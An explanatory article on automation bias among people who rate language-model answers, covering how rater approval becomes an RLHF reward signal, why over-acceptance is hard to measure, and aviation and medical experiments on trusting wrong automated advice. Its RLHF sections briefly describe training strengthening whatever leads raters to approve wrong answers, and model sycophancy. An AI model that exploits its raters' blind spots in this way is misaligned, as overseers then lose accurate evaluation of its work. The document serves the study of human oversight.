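# Automation bias among human raters and judges of language-model outputs

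## How people rate model answers, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking other available information. Researchers first studied it among pilots who relied on cockpit aids. It is also a concern when people score, compare or check the answers of language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who do this work to train or evaluate models are called raters or annotators. Experiments on AI oversight also use judges, people who must decide which answer is true with help from a model.

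Developers use raters' verdicts to compare models and to train new ones. When a rater approves a wrong answer, the error distorts the comparison, and a later model can learn from that answer.

### From a verdict to a training signal

The simplest rating is a score for a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, gives a typical scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 2 means it is partially correct but confusing or incomplete. Because one score covers both accuracy and readability, nobody can tell from a 4 whether the rater checked the facts. Chatbot applications often reduce the scale to a thumbs up or thumbs down.

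Developers more often ask for a pairwise comparison. The rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes marking how much better it is. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale in some early work has no tie option. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. Comparison is attractive because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

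A correctness verdict is stricter: the rater marks an answer, or each step of its reasoning, as right or wrong.

A model may produce millions of answers during training, too many for people to rate them all. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a new answer. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the procedure for an early open chatbot. Annotators chose between two answers at a time, over a million times in all, and the reward model learned from their choices to make similar ones automatically.

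The usual mathematics comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting who wins a paired contest. The reward model gives each answer a score. If two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so a score has no absolute meaning. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each choice's predicted probability.

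The formula also shows that a bias shared by raters does more harm than random mistakes. Suppose that careful raters, comparing a right answer with a wrong but confidently worded one, pick the right one 90% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the right answer 2.2 points higher. If half of these raters guess instead, the right answer is picked 70% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.85. If that half always picks the confidently worded answer, the right answer is picked only 45% of the time, and the wrong one gets the higher score. More data can make up for random mistakes, but more data from raters with the same bias only makes the reward model learn the wrong order more reliably.

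Developers can use correctness verdicts to train an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability that an answer is right. Each training example is labeled 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a rater supplies the label and approves a wrong answer, the model is trained to treat that answer as right.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting version. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to approve. Because it uses approval as a proxy for quality, training may also strengthen whatever leads raters to approve wrong answers.

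The cycle then repeats. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the current version of their model or a closely related one, because other models write differently and their mistakes are less instructive. The answers raters see therefore change over time and, if training works, contain fewer errors. In multi-turn conversations, the chosen answer commonly becomes part of the text the model replies to next, so a wrong choice early on can affect everything after it.

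### What people still rate in 2026

Human raters now do only part of this work. In AI feedback, another language model compares or scores the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running the code or comparing a final number with the known solution. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of the same judgement from a model at less than a cent.

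Models have largely taken over writing example answers, but their role in producing preference data is less settled. Academic studies find that AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the correct answers used in benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the tasks of its crowd workers.

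Some of these raters are now specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, which place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors each day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

A good deal of human work has also shifted from judging answers to writing the criteria for judging them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a former journalist whom Mercor hired for a project with several hundred others. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what makes that answer ideal. Each task took hours. On her next project she graded real chatbot conversations on criteria that included how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone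 was suitable. Detailed lists of criteria, known as rubrics, let a language model do the grading afterwards. If a rubric leaves out a factual check, the model may never make it.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. The rule understates human bias in the case of over-acceptance, which means approving wrong model answers more often than the available evidence and time would justify. If many raters approve the same sort of wrong answer, their error is a bias, and averaging will not remove it. Lambert's textbook also lists several such biases in human preference data, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to let the opening words decide the comparison.

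### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice when other information contradicts it or could have been checked. For example, a rater might mark a model's summary of a contract as correct even though the contract, open in the next window, gives a different date. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. A rater might approve a program once the two faulty lines flagged by an automatic checker are fixed, and miss a third that they would have found by reading the program.

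The definitions fit rating less well than they fit a cockpit. A warning light gives advice about a separate thing, such as an engine, and the pilot can check the engine's state on other instruments. A rater usually has no separate source of advice. The model's answer is both the thing being inspected and the advice, since stating something plainly amounts to recommending that the reader believe it. Commission errors still apply fairly well, because the rater accepts the answer without opening the source. Omission errors in the strict sense require an additional tool that is supposed to raise an alarm.

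Automation bias fits pairwise comparison even less well. Both answers come from a machine, so a tendency to side with the machine does not predict which one the rater will choose. The rater can still skip the checking and choose based on some other feature.

### Three things that look like automation bias

One such feature is fluency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. This can happen without any particular trust in machines, since the same rater might be equally impressed by a polished paragraph from a human expert. An experimenter can separate this preference from trust in machines by keeping the text fixed and changing the stated author, or by keeping the claims and the author fixed and changing the polish. If only the polish makes a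 difference, raters are showing a preference for fluent text. In some tasks that preference is not a mistake, because the instructions ask for clear and pleasant prose.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes. It resembles automation bias when the model agrees with the rater. When the model contradicts the rater, automation bias favours accepting the model's answer and confirmation bias favours rejecting it. To tell which is at work, an experimenter has to ask for the rater's own opinion before showing the answer. The two are easiest to distinguish at the start of a task, because a rater who has accepted the model's answer as a first guess can then look selectively for support for it, and both biases push toward approval. In some projects, the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies, and may well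 like an answer that repeats an opinion they put in the prompt. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether different people should do the two jobs to avoid sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user).

Sometimes a rater cannot check an answer. A rater with three minutes, no medical training and no access to the literature has little basis for judging a medical answer except the model's track record. If the model is right 95% of the time, accepting its answer is reasonable, and an occasional wrong approval is not a sign of automation bias, which by definition requires that other information was available. An experimenter can test whether a lack of time or information caused the errors by giving the same people more time or better sources and seeing whether they catch more. They may not if the task is beyond them. Inability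 to check is likely to be mistaken for automation bias more often as companies keep their human raters for the hardest questions, where checking is most difficult.

In ordinary rating data, all of these look the same: a wrong answer was approved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that such labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous questions and the wording of the instructions. A dataset that contains only verdicts cannot show how much each factor contributed.

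### Measuring over-acceptance

In everyday rating work, nobody knows which answers were wrong, so wrong approvals can't be counted. Agreement among raters doesn't help much, because raters who all trust the same confidently worded answer will agree even if it is wrong. Researchers therefore need items with a gold label, a verdict treated as correct, which usually comes from experts or tests without a tight time limit. Experts make mistakes and tests have gaps, so some apparent rater errors are actually errors in the label.

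On such items, the central measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater marks as correct. For pairwise comparisons, the nearest equivalent is the share of wrong choices among pairs with exactly one right answer. This measure must exclude pairs with two wrong answers, because choosing the less bad one doesn't mean the rater thinks it is correct.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the gold label, is a poor substitute. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. Rater A accepts everything, so 80 of A's verdicts are correct. Rater B checks the answers, accepting 72 of the 80 right ones and rejecting 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 84 of B's verdicts are correct, only four more than A's.

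Then the model improves until 95 answers in 100 are right, while B still accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Over many batches, B correctly accepts 85.5 answers and correctly rejects 3 per 100, on average.

| | Rater A, who accepts everything | Rater B, who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when 80% of answers are right | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy when 95% of answers are right | 95% | 88.5% |
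| False positive rate in both cases | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100, with the better model | 5 | 2 |

Neither rater has changed, but A has gone from four points behind B to six and a half points ahead. With B's rates, the two are equally accurate when the model is right six times in seven, or about 86% of the time. Above that, a company that ranks its raters by overall accuracy will put A, who never reads the answers, first. B falls behind because right answers are now more common, and overall accuracy counts each right answer that B rejects the same as each wrong answer that A accepts. A rater could also reach a false positive rate of zero by rejecting everything, so that rate is informative only alongside the share of right answers the rater accepts.

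Even then, B's 40% may include errors that were too hard to catch in the time allowed. To measure automation bias, a study needs a comparison, for instance with similar people who judge the same claims from the same sources without seeing the model's argument for them. If they approve 35% of the wrong claims, the model's presentation can account for about five percentage points of B's rate, and the difficulty of the task can account for much of the rest.

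The false positive rate is also harder to measure when the model is accurate. At 95% accuracy, a sample of 100 answers contains about five wrong ones, so a single verdict changes the measured rate by 20 percentage points. Collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 2,000 gold-labelled items. Researchers can instead choose a set in which, say, half the answers are wrong, but raters who see errors that often may become more suspicious than they would be at work, where one answer in twenty is wrong.

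## Flight-simulator experiments on trusting automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared two groups of people on the same simulated flight task, one with a machine's advice and one without. NASA funded the work, and Skitka's final report to the agency, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail, along with several follow-ups.

### An aid that raised the score and caused new errors

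Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. At the same time, they watched a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a colored triangle on the map, they had to press the button for that color. When a gauge moved into its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if the gauges went red together. If they didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 such events.

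Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed messages in a corner of the screen announcing events and recommending responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, and that all the other instruments were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave wrong advice on six others. Skitka therefore calls it 94% reliable for each kind of error, though it handled only 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students could have responded correctly to every event by watching the other instruments and ignoring the aid.

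Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Both groups had the same gauges and the same map, so the difficulty of the events can't explain the gap. The aided students' misses are omission errors in the strict sense.

Commission errors were even more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, although the instruments contradicted all of them. Of the 39 students in this analysis, only one followed none and nine followed all six. The other group received no directives, and its overall score implies that it almost always handled these six events correctly.

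The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 1999 paper leads with the finding that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session, the aid added about eleven correct responses to a user's total and removed about six. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop raising their total score once it mishandled about one event in five. Even this aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on an event where it failed did more than 1.8 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. The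 total score does not show the new errors, much as overall accuracy does not reveal a rater who accepts everything.

The aid did not free up much attention for other work either. Students with it tracked the target no better than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult.

### The students did not overrate the aid

Overestimating the aid probably doesn't explain the students' behavior, because their own estimates of its reliability were too low. On average, they believed that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. All of them also remembered that the gauges were accurate. They therefore had good reason to check the gauges, which were a few centimeters away on the same screen.

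When Skitka compared individual students, their beliefs about the aid were still related to their errors. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). But the experimenters asked for these estimates after the session, so the causation could run the other way, because students who caught the aid's mistakes would naturally recall more of them.

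Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreement that the aid had let the student off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. This fits one explanation Skitka and her colleagues gave the trade magazine Aviation Today, that people tend to work less hard in a group than alone and may treat a computer as another member of the group. The researchers also suggested that people obey a computer as an authority, but the experiment supports that idea less, since the students rated the aid well below the gauges it contradicted.

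### A second person, a reminder and a warning

If students rely on the aid to monitor the instruments, a second person watching the instruments might catch what they miss. Skitka tested this with 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons while a co-pilot helped watch the instruments. The experimenters also gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

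The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students who worked alone. Across all conditions, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six each. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit from a second person but could have missed a small one. It is also weak evidence about a colleague whose only job is to check, because the co-pilots had their own work to do.

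The same experiment varied what the students were told beforehand. Those told only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those told that they must check every directive followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group, which also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. This was significantly fewer than in either of the other groups, but still more than two in five. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive, which made no difference.

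Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that training about the bias helped with wrong directives but not with events that the aid failed to announce. A likely reason is that a directive gives people a moment to remember the warning. Without that prompt, they will catch an event only if they scan the instruments constantly.

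### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little experience. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerized cockpits. The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, expecting this to make them more careful, but it had no significant effect.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls a retrospective analysis in which pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers had not created this difference in how accountable pilots felt, so the evidence is weaker than a planned comparison. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case persuading a careless pilot to feel accountable would change nothing.

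According to Aviation Today, pilots in the research program flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five signs, besides a warning message, that accompany a real engine fire. During the flight, the warning system displayed a false fire message with none of those signs, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

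Part of the explanation may be what the pilots remembered. Mosier reports that pilots in these studies recalled several indicators that confirmed the fire and gave them as the reason for shutting down the engine, although none had been present. She calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experts know what a real fire looks like and may see what they expect. Asking these pilots whether they had checked would therefore have produced sincere but wrong answers.

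A 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder included a control group of pilots without an automated aid, which the fire-message experiment lacked. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the 2001 experiment, in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. Automated aids helped considerably when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. Expertise did not eliminate the problem for pilots, or for doctors in later medical studies.

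### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A person can make a commission error because they never saw the contrary evidence, or because they saw it but gave it too little weight when the advice came from a computer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) draws a similar distinction. The two causes need different remedies, since placing the evidence where people can't miss it will help only those who would not otherwise have looked.

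Skitka tried to find out which of the two was at work by giving participants the gauge readings, so that they didn't have to look for them. Seventy students read that they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were each correct (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

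Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student sided with the computer and −1 if the student sided with the gauges. Because the design treated the two sources alike, a general preference for computers would have pushed the average above zero. The overall average was 0.01. It was −0.01 among the 69 students who read a story about a car with a possible oil problem, and 0.04 among the 61 who read one about an overheating nuclear reactor. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task had failed to look at the instruments rather than discounted them.

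In two of the stories, the car and the reactor, students showed a different bias, toward action. One source recommended doing something and the other recommended leaving things alone, and students tended to side with the first. For the reactor, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. This complicates the original flight experiment, where the aid always recommended pressing something and the instruments often implied that no response was needed. Students may have followed some of the 3.92 wrong directives because they preferred to act when in doubt, and they might also have followed some of them if a human voice had given the same advice.

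The stories also differ from working in a cockpit. The students had nothing else to do, were told about the contradiction, and knew exactly how reliable each source was. Under those conditions, people as a group don't favor a computer. This makes it plausible that the busy students had failed to look, but the evidence is indirect because nobody recorded what they looked at. An average near zero can also hide opposite leanings. In the airliner story, the students' scores clustered around two values, one favoring the computer and the other favoring the gauges.

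### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined these findings with research on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated process too little. They argued that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

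Their model starts with a person's inclination to leave a task to a machine, which depends on the person's attitudes and on features of the system, such as how reliable it has been and how much of the work it does. When other tasks compete for attention, people take attention away from the part that the machine seems to have under control. They look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without really taking it in.

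Skipping a check usually does no visible harm because the machine is usually right. The person saves effort, which encourages them to check even less the next time. When the machine fails, a person who isn't checking misses a problem it didn't flag (an omission error) or follows its wrong advice (a commission error). A person who notices the failure loses trust and starts checking again, so experience can lead people to check either less or more.

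This model accounts for several of Skitka's results. The joystick task competed for attention throughout the session, and the co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve. The model also explains how students could rate the aid below its true reliability and still follow it, since a low opinion of the aid does not by itself make people check the gauges. The people who read the written stories had no competing task and showed no general preference for the computer.

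### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues tested parts of the model with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid displayed a diagnosis. Readings from tanks and valves stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then remained visible for ten seconds, so the experimenters could record exactly which readings people looked at. Participants also had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. All the participants were engineering students with several hours of training, and the experimenters had warned them to check each diagnosis.

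In the first experiment, 42 participants worked with one of three versions of the aid. Each version gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, while one of 14 people who worked without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The versions differed in how much of the repair they carried out, but this did not significantly affect how many participants accepted the error.

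Eleven of those 18 people had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so commission errors do not come only from failing to look. The other seven had skipped some of the readings. The timing of the clicks may explain why the eleven still accepted the diagnosis. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as if something had made them pause. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis moved through the readings at their usual pace.

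The eleven might have understood the readings and trusted the aid anyway. In a second experiment, with 88 new participants, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after participants decided whether to accept a wrong diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Eleven of the new participants had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was actually much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

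That last count supports Skitka's view that people rarely discount contrary evidence knowingly, although eleven errors are too few for a firm estimate. It also corrects her account by showing that some people look at the correct information and still make the error. The misremembered nitrogen flow resembles the pilots' phantom fire indicators, except that here a log proves the correct information had been on the screen. A record of which sources someone opened therefore overstates how much they checked.

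The second experiment also tested how experience changes behavior by giving half the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an earlier one. The early-failure group needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, but they kept checking more thoroughly. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Experiencing a single failure seems to have affected behavior more than the warning that both groups had received.

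The results give less support to the idea that people grow careless as correct advice accumulates. Among those who had seen no failure, trust rose over the session, but six of 22 people accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did after twenty. The numbers are small, and a session of a few hours may be too short to show habits that develop over months of work.

Time pressure also reduces checking. Mosier describes a study she and her colleagues published in 2007, in which pilots had to diagnose problems from cockpit information. When indicators conflicted, pilots took longer and checked more of them. When they also had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were right less often.

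More recent work shows why a general trust rating is a poor guide to these errors. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision warning aid. One version of the aid tended to miss dangers and another to give false alarms, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with both, but people acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

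Much of that is sensible. If an aid rarely gives a false alarm, its alarms deserve attention, and if it gives an alarm at the slightest sign of trouble, its silence is reassuring. But it means that two people who trust an aid equally little can be prone to different mistakes. Someone who acts readily on its warnings risks commission errors, while someone who relies on its silence risks omission errors.

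## Doctors given wrong computer advice

Doctors have used automated advice for decades. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The figures don't show how often these clinicians would have made the same mistake without the label.

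### Prescription warnings

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, compared prescribing with and without computer advice among 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system, entering a list of medicines for each patient. Every list contained one prescription that was dangerous to that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

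In three of the cases, the system gave no warnings. In another three, it warned only about the dangerous prescription. In the remaining three, it did not warn about the dangerous prescription but did warn about a safe medicine. Students could respond to a warning by removing the medicine or by typing a reason for keeping it. They could open a standard drug reference from the warning or from the main screens. The experimenters told them that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always check them, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

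| Share of cases in which students | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students who received wrong warnings missed 77.8% of the dangerous prescriptions, but they would probably have missed about 49% without computer help, because the task was hard for them. The faulty system accounts for the other 29 percentage points. When students withheld a safe medicine, the false warning was almost always the reason, since they rarely withheld one without it. A few may have been cautious, because leaving out a medicine can seem safer than giving a harmful one, but checking the reference would have settled the question.

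Across both kinds of error, correct warnings prevented about 43 errors per 100 cases and wrong warnings caused about 86. If students behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, the system would reduce total errors when it was right in more than two-thirds of cases. In the experiment, it was right in only half the cases where it was switched on. The calculation treats a missed danger and a withheld medicine as equally bad, which they often aren't.

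The 29 points don't measure the effect of missing warnings alone, because every case with a missing warning also had a false one. Each case contained exactly one real error, and correct warnings came one to a case, so a student who had removed the safe medicine could easily have believed the problem was solved. In the flight simulator, by contrast, the aid's missed alerts and wrong directives came at separate times.

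Lyell and colleagues also tested whether longer cases or interruptions would strengthen or weaken the bias. The longer cases had eight medicines instead of three and 17 pieces of information instead of six. The interruptions were pop-up tasks in which the student had to collect three numbers and calculate a dose before going on. Neither change affected the bias. The result for longer cases is not very informative, because the extra length did not make the errors much harder to find. Students without warnings missed 48.3% of the dangerous prescriptions in the long cases and 45.8% in the short ones.

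The medical students worked on short, uninterrupted cases and had no second job like the joystick task in the flight simulator, yet wrong warnings still raised the share of missed dangers by 33 points. Automation bias can therefore occur without competition for attention. Skitka's students showed no such bias in the written stories, where the contrary evidence was on the page, but the medical students had to open a reference to find it. The effort of checking may matter even when people have time for it.

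### When doctors change a right answer

Researchers can also identify harm from wrong advice by recording a doctor's answer before the advice appears. In a doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) did this with 26 general practitioners in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each chose a prescription for 20 cases, saw the computer's advice, and could then change the answer. The advice was right 70% of the time.

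The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right answer with a wrong one in 5.2%. The second figure understates the effect of wrong advice because it is a share of all 520 cases, most of which could not have produced this error. Only 156 cases came with wrong advice, and the doctors had probably answered about half of those correctly beforehand. If all 27 harmful changes followed wrong advice, the doctors abandoned roughly a third of their right answers that the advice contradicted.

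By the same arithmetic, the doctors corrected about 38% of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice, only slightly more than the 34% of right answers they abandoned after seeing wrong advice. On these rough figures, they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy improved mainly because the computer was right more often than they were.

Goddard's experiment grew out of a 2012 systematic review, written with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, of studies on automation bias in medicine and other fields. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade publication PSQH, reports that clinicians in the health studies changed their own correct decisions to follow wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. Few of the studies were designed to measure the bias, and Goddard describes evidence from such studies as scarce.

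Goddard identified influences ranging from workplace culture to software design. Six seemed promising enough to test: task difficulty, time pressure, trust in the system, confidence in one's own decision, experience with decision aids, and clinical experience. The evidence on experience was mixed. According to PSQH's summary, the review found that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but that familiarity with a system can also lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

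In the experiment with general practitioners, trust in the particular system, confidence in the initial answer and the difficulty of the case all influenced how often doctors changed their answers. Age, experience with decision aids and general trust in such systems had no significant association with how often they did so. Goddard had to drop the test of time pressure because too few doctors responded to the invitation.

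Doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often, but they did not make significantly more harmful changes. Changing answers more often is not necessarily harmful, because a doctor who readily accepts advice also benefits when the advice is right. The study had only 27 harmful changes to analyze, so it could easily have missed a real effect of experience.

### Radiologists and a purported AI

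Radiologists' experience made a clear difference in a study of breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category to show with each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

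| Mammograms graded correctly | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. In a screening program, that mistake can send healthy women for further tests.

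A simulated aid let the researchers decide exactly which suggestions were wrong and collect enough errors to compare the three groups, but the results don't show how often such mistakes happen in clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 images is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that nothing was at stake for a patient. It concludes that the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't estimate the effect in routine screening.

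The artificial errors could distort the result in either direction. If noticing several of them made the radiologists wary, people using a more accurate system would defer to its rare errors even more often. But a real system's mistakes might be easier to recognize than invented ones, and so followed less often.

The study is also limited because no readings were done without a suggestion, so the falls in the table only compare wrong advice with correct advice. Correct suggestions probably helped the less experienced radiologists, because the three groups scored within three points of one another when they had them, and differences in skill would normally produce a wider gap. If so, part of the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers comes from losing that help, but the figures don't show how much.

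*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids this problem because its nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Great experience seems to have protected readers fully here but only partly in the mammography study. However, with nine readers in three groups, one or two individuals could account for much of the difference.

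Experienced professionals still made omission errors in an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms, once with AI prompts and once without. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that missing prompts affected both where they looked and how they judged what they saw. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this figure, too, is evidence of a weakness but not a measure of how often it matters.

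Some of what these studies measure may not depend on computers. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that they trusted advice in general rather than machines in particular. The mammography study had no human adviser for comparison, so its results fit either explanation.

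### Physicians who could consult ChatGPT

A prescription warning is a short message about one medicine, and a BI-RADS suggestion is a single category. Sánchez suggests that a language model's advice is harder to check because it gives a diagnosis and the reasons for it. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

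Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model in a randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

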